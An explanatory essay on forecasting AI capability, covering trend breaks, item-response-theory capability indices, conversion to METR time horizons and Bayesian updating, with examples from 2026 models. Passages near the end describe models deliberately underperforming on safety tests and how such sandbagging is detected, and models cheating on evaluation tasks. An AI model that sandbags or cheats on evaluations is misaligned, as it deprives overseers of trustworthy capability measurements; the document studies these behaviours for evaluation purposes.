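A change in the growth rate is hard to see at first. Suppose the doubling time suddenly drops from 131 days to half that. After 131 days, the capability of the best models has doubled twice, which puts it one doubling above the old trend line. If models normally scatter around the line by half a doubling, a single new model only begins to look unusual at that point. A forecaster could reasonably keep using the old trend until then, and the resulting estimate would end up at half the true value.

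Analysts look for such changes by fitting a line with a bend in it:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ).

The slope is b before date τ and b + c afterwards, so progress has sped up by a factor of (b + c)/b. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne describes Anthropic fitting a two-piece trend of this kind to its own capability index.

A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so the analyst needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* chose between straight and bent lines with the Bayesian information criterion, which in its usual form is

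n log(RSS/n) + k log n.

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared gaps between the models and the line, and k is the number of quantities fitted. The criterion favors the version with the lowest value. A bend adds two quantities, the date and the change in slope, so with 20 models it lowers the value only if it reduces RSS by more than about 26%. Epoch also considered smooth curves, such as quadratic and exponential ones, in which progress speeds up gradually with no break date.

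A jump in level can look much like a change in slope. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. A single unusually good model might add 5 extra points, after which the old rate resumes, or the rate might double to 20 points a year. After six months, the index would be up 10 points in either case. After two years, it would be up 25 points with the jump and 40 with the doubled rate.

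This question arose in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether Anthropic had built a larger model than usual, since leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier above the Opus models. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The article also suggested that Anthropic's index might exaggerate the jump if the company optimised its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones. There was only one model after the jump, which was too little data to settle the question.

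### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on more data than the public models provide. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR worked with internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

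Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is rightly wider than the statistical interval, which can't account for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because of newer, unreleased models. METR's report calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

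The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the three internal models also help distinguish a jump from a change in slope. The public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate. On thezvi's reading, the internal models rule that out because they continue the steeper line. However, models at the end of a period affect its slope especially strongly, so errors in these three scores would matter more than errors in scores from the middle of the period.

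Analysts who combine public and internal models must also date them the same way. If they date public models by release and internal ones by the end of training, the internal models appear several weeks or months too early. The trend line then looks steeper even if the rate of progress hasn't changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This counts against the idea that Anthropic merely started spending more on each model, although it doesn't show that Mythos was a normal size for its date. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae gives METR's estimate as around 80%, with a great deal of uncertainty. If METR is right, the acceleration could continue or even increase as the models improve, whereas a single large investment in computing power would have a more limited effect.

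Staff estimates support the direction of the change but give little information about its size. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The employees had answered quickly, and faster work by individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount when other steps, such as waiting for experiments, stay slow.

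METR also gave reasons why 1.9 might be misleading. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on those than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. But METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress in the next 12 months, so the historical figure may understate the future rate. METR's view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

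Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster. His agreement provides some reassurance about the data, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its progress.

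Few people had predicted the acceleration. Thezvi says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in effective compute, supposing that AI systems already outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The median estimates were only 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. METR's finding doesn't refute these forecasts, because a threefold acceleration is larger than its central estimate and effective compute is a different measure from a benchmark index. But it does suggest that forecasters should allow for larger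 changes in the trend than they usually have.

Applying the factor of 1.9 directly to time horizons would be a mistake. If horizons had been doubling every 89 days, the new doubling time would be 47 days, and 12 hours in early February 2026 would become about 420 hours by early October. That is more than ten working weeks, while the reported time horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about one. Astra is a public model from another company, so the comparison doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. But the calculation assumes that a point on the index always corresponds to the same percentage increase in the time horizon, and the error from even a small departure from that assumption grows quickly over several doublings.

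## Predicting a missing result from other benchmarks

A trend line gives the time horizon of a typical leading model on a given date, but not whether a particular new model is above or below the line. Developers usually publish a new model's scores on several other benchmarks on the day they release it, weeks before METR has a result. A forecaster can combine those scores into a capability index and convert the index into a time horizon.

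### How an index links models that took different tests

Exam boards face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers and one paper is harder. They use item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

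Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means the tasks are similarly difficult, so scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small range of capability. Ho and colleagues use average scores because answers to individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. The drawback is that splitting one benchmark in half would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

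In this invented example, two models have no test in common. Suppose we already know the difficulty and slope of three benchmarks from other models' results.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 2 | 88% | not tested |
| Second | 1.5 | 2 | 73% | not tested |
| Third | 2.5 | 3 | not tested | 50% |

Solving the equation for capability gives

C = D + (1/α) log(score/(1 − score)).

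Both of A's scores imply a capability of 2.0, and B's score implies 2.5. Putting these capabilities back into the original equation gives the missing scores. A should score about 18% on the third benchmark, and B should score about 95% on the first and 88% on the second. If A's two scores had implied different capabilities, the fitted value would have been between them.

The comparison depends on other models that took tests from both groups. Without them, we could add 1 to both B's capability and the third benchmark's difficulty, and every predicted score in the table's filled cells would stay the same. Ho and colleagues use least squares to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from 1,324 scores. The scores cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations are missing. Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores.

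The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, and even those depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A differently shaped curve would make some differences larger and others smaller.

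Epoch AI refits the whole ECI when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that when a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example from different reasoning-length settings, the ECI uses the highest.

### From the index to a time horizon

To convert capability into a horizon, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that METR had measured and kept the rest for testing. The result was

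time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

Model A in the example would have a horizon of about 16 minutes and model B one of about 1 hour 44 minutes. The horizon doubles each time capability rises by 0.19. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR's estimate at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes.

On the models kept for testing, the fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average. This is surprising because it tests software repair and METR's tasks are also largely software, but the result probably reflects how few models had taken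 both. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but on only about ten models.

When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. That is 3.2 doublings, which would put its horizon at about 33 hours, up from GPT-5's 214 minutes and not far below the working week that METR reportedly found for such models. This is a good result for a rule of thumb applied over more than a year of progress, but some of the agreement must be luck, because the interval for GPT-5 alone spans a factor of four.

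### Two models in February 2026

A harder test is to predict METR's result for a new model within days of its release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Before METR published a time horizon for either model, a forecaster asked Twitter followers to predict both. Their predictions averaged 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 hours for Codex.

The forecaster then extended the ECI with four benchmarks on which developers had reported recent models' scores. To convert scores on this index into time horizons, the forecaster fitted a regression to eight models that METR had measured, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The resulting estimate for Codex was close to the poll's, but the estimate for Opus was far higher than the poll's.

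The difference came largely from Opus's extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that the index rated as the hardest benchmark. Codex had no score on it. The only benchmark with scores for both models was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, where Codex was slightly ahead, 65% to 63%. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published the benchmarks on which their models did well, and instead guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

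Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many scores, including an exceptionally high one on ARC-AGI-2. When a model does much better on one benchmark than on the others, the fit accounts for part of the gap by lowering its estimate of that benchmark's difficulty. The new fit estimated ARC-AGI-2 to be easier than before and SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, to be more difficult. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had new scores, and Gemini took the lead with a predicted 11 hours.

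On 20 February, METR published results of 14.5 hours for Opus and 6.5 for Codex (*AGI Progress Journal*, 2026). In March, it corrected them to 12.0 and 5.8 hours, the values that Donahue (2026) lists in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* alongside index scores for 19 models. In a simple retrospective test on his data, a line fitted only to the 11 earlier models with index scores of at least 130 predicts 8.9 hours for Opus and 7.2 for Codex.

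| 50% time horizon | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll | 7.9 h | 8.7 h |
| Forecaster's guess before Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.7 h | 8.25 h |
| Line fitted to 11 earlier models | 8.9 h | 7.2 h |
| METR, first published | 14.5 h | 6.5 h |
| METR, after the March correction | 12.0 h | 5.8 h |

The poll ranked the two models in the wrong order, while the forecaster's index ranked them correctly until Gemini's scores reversed the order. For Opus, the poll was no better than extending Opus 4.5's horizon along the 131-day trend, which also gives about 8 hours. For Codex, the most accurate method would have been to assume the same horizon as its predecessor, GPT-5.2, which METR put at 5.9 hours.

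On both models together, however, the index did better than persistence, which here means predicting that each model will have the same horizon as the company's previous one. With errors measured on a logarithmic scale, the poll has a skill score of 0.58, the forecaster's guess 0.72 and the line fitted to earlier models 0.83. Two models are too few to establish that ranking, and the line benefits from some hindsight because Donahue's index scores date from April.

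Every prediction in the table was inside METR's intervals, which run from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus and from 3.2 to 14.3 hours for Codex, so part of the error may be in the measurements. On METR's private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 11 minutes. Compared with that figure, all three predictions would have been slightly too high rather than too low.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8

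Anthropic began publishing its own capability index with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The index uses Epoch's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. According to Donahue, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, fits a line relating the index scores to METR's time horizons. It uses scores read off a graph because Anthropic did not publish them in any other form. The line fits very closely (R² above 0.99) and predicts a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, and 18.8 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7.

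Donahue had made a rival prediction on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, using scores developers had reported for their own models. He expected horizons of about 16 hours and 2.7 hours.

METR's estimate of at least 16 hours at 50% is compatible with both predictions. The 80% horizon is more useful for comparing them, because it was within the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR found an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The prediction from Anthropic's index was 1.8 times too high, while Donahue's was 13% too low.

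That comparison may overstate the higher prediction's error. METR tested an early version from February or March, whereas both forecasts used scores from the version Anthropic announced in April. If horizons double every 131 days, two months of progress would lengthen them by a factor of 1.4, which would account for somewhat more than half of the error on a logarithmic scale. Models can also improve faster than the general trend during training. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant's follow-up, notes that AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions in some of its cyber tests. If the final version's 80% horizon were 1.5 times the early version's, it would be about 4.7 hours. The prediction from Anthropic's index would then be 18% too high, and Donahue's more than 40% too low.

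The follow-up also shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, but had used 25 for earlier launches. The other models' scores had also changed slightly in the new graph, so the consultant inferred that Anthropic had recalculated them all on the smaller set. The consultant then refitted the line.

| Predicted horizon | 50%, first graph | 50%, new graph | 80%, first graph | 80%, new graph |
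|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h | 15.4 h | 2.6 h | 2.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 h | – | 2.8 h |
| Mythos Preview, launch version | 40.3 h | 33.8 h | 5.5 h | 4.6 h |

The predictions for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fell by about 15 to 18%, although the models had not changed. An R² above 0.99 did not reveal this source of error, because it measures how well the line fits one set of index scores, not how those scores would change with other benchmarks. In the first graph, Anthropic had also mistakenly set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, while Epoch uses the June version, which has the same name. A constant shift in every score would not alter the predicted horizons, but it would mislead anyone who applied Epoch's conversion to a score from Anthropic's graph.

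### Few models and a long reach

METR has measured only a few dozen models, and a new leading model usually has a higher index score than any of them. For a straight-line fit, the standard error of a prediction at index score x is

s√(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of models in the fit, and x̄ is their average score. The last term grows as x moves away from the average. In Donahue's data, 13 models score at least 130 and average 157, and he gives Mythos Preview a score of 186.6. The line through those 13 models predicts 16.8 hours for Mythos, with a 95% interval of about 10.6 to 26.6 hours. With the same scatter, the interval for a model with an average score would be only slightly narrower relative to its prediction. Distance from the average is therefore only a moderate problem by itself, as long as the true relationship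 is a straight line.

The larger risk is that the relationship changes where there are no data. Donahue fitted six different curves to all 19 models. All six had an R² above 0.9, but their predictions for Mythos's horizon ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. The cubic curve had the highest R², 0.978, but its prediction of 7.7 hours was the least believable because it is shorter than the horizon of Opus 4.6, a weaker model. A flexible curve can fit the existing points closely and still turn in the wrong direction just beyond them.

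Donahue also used leave-one-out validation, which removes each model in turn and predicts it from the others. Restricted to 14 newer models, the straight line had a median error of 9%. But most of those models fall between others, so predicting them is interpolation. Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the measured models, and Donahue's line gives it about 9 hours, roughly 25% too low. That 25% error is a better guide than the median to the likely error for a record-setting model.

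### Benchmarks that the developer chose

On release day, nearly all of a model's scores come from its developer, who can choose which to publish. Suppose a model's results on 12 benchmarks scatter around its general capability with a standard deviation of 0.15 on Ho and colleagues' scale. If the developer published only the best four, the model's apparent capability would rise by about 0.15. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula would then overestimate the time horizon by about 75%, even though every published score was correct.

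If all developers had always been equally selective, this would largely cancel out, because the models in the regression would have inflated scores too. The problem arises when the regression line is fitted to independently tested older models and a new model has only its developer's scores, as in the February forecasts. Developers' scores may also be slightly high on the benchmarks they do report, but this effect is small compared with that of selecting benchmarks. Donahue cites 180 comparisons in which developers' figures averaged 1.13 percentage points higher than other results (interval 0.58 to 1.74).

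Epoch AI reduces the problem by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, and it requires at least four benchmarks before it gives a model an ECI score. These rules make the index more reliable but slower, so a forecaster who wants an estimate on the first day has to rely more on the scores the developer chose to publish. Neither approach corrects for a developer that trains specifically for well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) do this more aggressively than others.

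### One number for many abilities

An index assumes that a model which is better at one kind of task is usually better at the rest. Several results support this as an approximation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape at different overall levels. In most systems, language was among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests this is because all these models learned mainly by predicting internet text. That argument has weakened as developers have put more effort into reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task, such as programming.

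General indices also tend to agree with one another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 across 20 models between the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and six other measures, including the ECI. The lowest correlation was with ratings based on people's votes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because such indices can share benchmarks and newer models do better than older ones on almost any measure.

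The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They cite Greg Burnham's analysis of similar data, in which he found a second component after general capability and named it "Claudiness". Models with a high value are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

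METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so an index that also includes vision and mathematics should underestimate Claude models' horizons. The forecast error on Opus 4.6 fits this. But in the forecaster's data from before February, Anthropic's models had done slightly worse than predicted and several OpenAI models had done better. Models do specialise, but forecasters can't yet reliably correct for this for each company.

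Based on the scores Meta reported, its Muse Spark model gets 167.7 on Donahue's index, almost level with Claude Opus 4.5. Donahue's line predicts a horizon of about five hours for it. That estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because much of Muse Spark's score comes from images and health questions, and it trailed Opus 4.6 on most of the tests of independent work that Donahue lists.

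One remedy is an index for each field. Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on a common scale, so a model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch's method to computer-science research and development. Its index uses more information from each attempt, including how far the result fell short of a human reference solution, and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has developed BenchMIRT, which estimates several abilities at once from results on individual questions, even when a single benchmark tests a mix of them. Estimating more abilities requires more data, and very little is available on the day a model is released.

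### Item response theory with few test-takers

Exam boards can fit their statistical models to thousands of pupils, but AI evaluators have far fewer test-takers and often far more questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the consequences with simulated data, in which the true abilities and difficulties are known. They compared four ways of fitting the statistical model under 18,000 conditions, using realistic values from six benchmarks. The classical methods sometimes failed on very large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle them, but produced unreliable rankings and estimates of question difficulty when there were few AI models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

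Those conditions are common. Developers release models in families and keep catching up with each other, so abilities tend to form clusters. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found that the bell-curve assumption does not always hold for language models.

The instability can be severe even with a large sample by AI standards. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They split the models in half, picked the 25 questions that best separated the models in one half, and checked those questions on the other. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A question can divide a small group of models perfectly by chance, which makes it look far better at separating models than it is. Adding a statistical penalty on extreme values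 raised the figure to 68%.

These findings weaken claims about single questions more than they weaken the ECI. Ho and colleagues had about five scores for every quantity they estimated, and averaging over a benchmark removes much of the noise. Their index also predicted held-out time horizons fairly well, which is a more direct test than any simulation. The warning does apply at the top of the scale, where there are few models and few benchmarks hard enough to separate them. Anthropic acknowledged this for Mythos Preview, whose score had a wide margin of error because most benchmarks in the index were well below its level. Ho and colleagues add that their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. ARC-AGI-2's estimated difficulty fell after Gemini 3.1 Pro, as we would expect from such an error.

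Item response theory can also help testers recognise a suspicious result. Once they know how hard each question is, they can check whether a model fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to behave with exaggerated caution on selected parts of a safety test. A check of this kind caught at least 80% of the cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. If a model changes its behaviour equally on all questions, its answers can still look normal, and testers need an earlier estimate for the same model to notice the change. The models in this experiment were following an instruction, so models that hold back on their own initiative may be harder to catch.

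### What a general index says about biology

The time horizon is close to what general indices already measure. Someone worried about biological weapons needs to know whether a model can help with a narrow set of dangerous tasks, and it is less certain that this ability tracks a general index.

Scores on written science questions seem to be strongly linked to scores on general capability indexes. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between the Artificial Analysis index and GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics. A model far below the leaders on a general index is therefore unlikely to be ahead of them in textbook biology, unless its developer built it for that purpose.

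Other evidence shows that a general index can mispredict performance in a particular field. Muse Spark scored nine points below Claude Opus 4.6 on Donahue's index but 28 percentage points higher on HealthBench Hard, a test of difficult health questions. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, which could apply to a model trained mainly on biological data. Epoch's cybersecurity index also includes many cyber benchmarks that its general index does not contain.

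Even a high correlation leaves considerable uncertainty. If the correlation between an index and a hazard score is ρ, knowing the index multiplies the standard deviation of a prediction by √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is 44% of the original.

The correlation is also lower among the leading models, which matter most. A figure of 0.9 across all models partly reflects the huge gap between old and new ones. If the leading models have a third of the full spread in index scores, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation among them falls to about 0.57. Knowing a leading model's index score would then reduce the standard deviation of its missing result by less than a fifth. An index could therefore separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model very well but be little help in judging which of two 2026 models is more dangerous.

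A general index also does not measure the practical parts of the hazard. *Frontier Lag* groups the benchmarks in the ECI into coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing. None of these groups covers laboratory work, where a novice may fail because of contaminated samples or poor technique. Two models with the same index score may also differ in how readily they answer dangerous questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on their safety benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Those benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, not biological skill, but users encounter both together.

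A forecaster could fit a biological test's scores to the index, using all models with results on both, and then check the predictions on new models, as Ho and colleagues did for the time horizon. The scatter around the fitted line would show how well a general index can substitute for the test. The test scores would have to come from versions of the models that rarely refuse, since a refusal lowers the score just as a wrong answer does.

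## Combining a weak measurement with a trend and other evidence

At the end of June 2026, anyone estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol had a trend line, a set of benchmark scores and METR's measurement. That measurement was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. Bayesian updating can combine all of this evidence, weighting each piece by how reliable it is.

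It starts from a prior, which gives each possible level of capability a probability before the result arrives. The result then moves the prior in proportion to how much likelier it is at one level than at another. For two levels, A and B, the rule is

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if A)/P(result if B).

If we give even odds to two possible horizons for Sol, 12.5 and 50 hours, and treat METR's intervals as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 11.3-hour reading (interval 5 to 40) is about 50 times as likely with the shorter horizon. That raises the probability of 12.5 hours from 50% to 98%. The 71-hour reading has a much wider interval (13 to 11,400) and is only 1.6 times as likely with the longer horizon, so it raises the probability of 50 hours from 50% to 62%. A completely uninformative result would be equally likely with either horizon and would leave the prior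 unchanged.

### Weighting by precision

A real estimate has to cover every possible horizon, not just two. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so that one unit is one doubling. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the measurement is y₁ with standard deviation r, the updated estimate is

(m/s² + y₁/r²)/(1/s² + 1/r²),

and its standard deviation is 1/√(1/s² + 1/r²). The quantity 1/s² is called the precision. Each source of evidence counts in proportion to its precision, so a measurement twice as uncertain as another gets a quarter of the weight.

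For Sol, a reasonable prior starts from the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend reaches about 25 hours by late June. For illustration, this example assumes that the prior has a standard deviation of one doubling. METR's intervals imply standard deviations of 0.77 doublings for the 11.3-hour reading and 2.5 doublings for the 71-hour reading.

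| Evidence | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 25 h | 6 to 97 h | 25% |
| Trend and 11.3-hour reading | 15 h | 7 to 35 h | 1% |
| Trend and 71-hour reading | 29 h | 8 to 102 h | 31% |

The 11.3-hour reading gets 63% of the weight in its estimate, and the 71-hour reading gets 14% in its own, so the second estimate is mostly the prior. The slowest and fastest trends from earlier would give priors of 19 and 36 hours. With those priors, the estimate would range from 14 to 17 hours using the first reading and from 23 to 40 hours using the second.

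The choice of models behind the prior affects the estimates even more. Starting instead from the 5.8 hours of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's model of the same date, gives a prior of 12 hours and lowers the two estimates to about 12 and 16 hours. An analyst can move the result considerably toward a preferred answer by choosing the prior, which is a good reason to publish the prior beside the result.

The bell curves are also a simplification, because METR's intervals stretch further upwards than downwards. If we give each curve a different width on each side, the estimates become 16 and 38 hours. We can't put both readings into one average, because they come from the same attempts scored under different rules, so the second adds no new observations. Someone who thinks the two rules are equally sensible should instead average the resulting probabilities, which gives a 16% chance of a horizon above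 40 hours.

Working on a logarithmic scale assumes that every doubling is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian found an exception between 2 and 30 minutes, but that range is far below the horizons here. Lewis (2026) objects more generally, in *General capability*, that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. On that view, the calculation is still a sensible way to estimate a time horizon, but a lead of two doublings doesn't measure how much more capable a model is in any broader sense.

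### Repeating the update over time

Engineers track moving objects from noisy readings with a Kalman filter, which repeats this weighted average whenever a reading arrives. Between readings, it moves the estimate along the expected path and increases the uncertainty. With the drift d and monthly scatter σ from the random walk described earlier, k months change the estimate to m + kd and its variance to s² + kσ². The next measurement then gets a weight of

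s²/(s² + r²),

where s² is the enlarged variance.

Suppose we are tracking OpenAI's best model and accept the 15-hour estimate in June. (Sol itself doesn't drift, since its weights are fixed.) With the earlier illustrative values, the estimate three months later is 25 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.06 doublings, which is about as uncertain as it was before METR ran the test. If a measurement as precise as the 11.3-hour reading arrived every three months, the filter would eventually give each new one about two-thirds of the weight.

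The filter works less well if its assumptions about growth are wrong. If progress doubled in speed and the analyst kept the old drift, the true horizon would end up about 1.3 times the estimate just after each test and 2.1 times just before the next. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness in engineering and addresses it by combining the filter with a detector for changes in the underlying process.

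### Bayesian methods in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to use Bayesian methods on ordinary benchmark results. *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Xiao, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's capability as a hidden quantity and calculates the probability that its value lies in each of several ranges. Even after a small test, an evaluator can then state the chance that a model surpasses a given baseline, which is the kind of answer needed to apply a capability threshold.

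*Don't Pass@k* (2025) estimates success rates from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. After eight failures in eight attempts, this prior gives a 95% probability that the success rate is below 28%. The ordinary upper bound from the same data was 31%, so the choice of method makes little difference here. The paper suggests that priors based on past runs could reduce the number of attempts needed, but warns that they may introduce hidden bias. It also notes that the method accounts only for uncertainty from a finite sample and can't correct for a biased set of tasks.

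An informative prior can do harm if its centre is wrong and its width is too small. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked language models to suggest the centre of the prior for regressions with little data. The suggestions helped on six of 18 problems and hurt on four. Letting the data determine the prior's width cut the harm from a wrong centre fourfold, compared with a fixed width. The Sol example also uses a fixed width, of one doubling. An analyst with enough past forecasts should replace it with the typical error of those forecasts.

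Not everyone accepts the need for priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small evaluations, takes a frequentist approach, though one of the intervals it recommends is Bayesian. It treats the choice between the two schools as less important than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty. That seems right for a large benchmark, but people interpreting a result like Sol's will use a prior whether or not they write it down.

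### METR's judgement on Sol

METR (2026) published no calculation of this kind. It set aside all three readings and based its judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

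Anyone could have made the trend argument before testing the model, and it would have sounded just as convincing if Sol had been a sudden leap in capability. One purpose of an evaluation is to detect such leaps. Large departures from the trend have been rare, which is a good reason to think a leap unlikely before testing, but the trend can't replace a test result showing that no leap occurred.

A prior with two parts shows how little the measurement adds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Sol is near the trend, at about 25 hours, and a 10% chance that it has jumped to about 200 hours, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. The 71-hour reading leaves the chance of a jump at 10%, because 71 is almost exactly halfway between 25 and 200 on a logarithmic scale. The chance rises somewhat if we allow for the interval's longer upper side. For a model on the trend, a reading this imprecise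 would be surprising only if it exceeded about 960 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour measurement lowers the estimated chance of a leap to below 0.1%, but only if we trust the rule used to produce it. That rule may underrate a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly. The calculation treats this possible bias as random noise, which makes the evidence against a leap look much stronger than it is.

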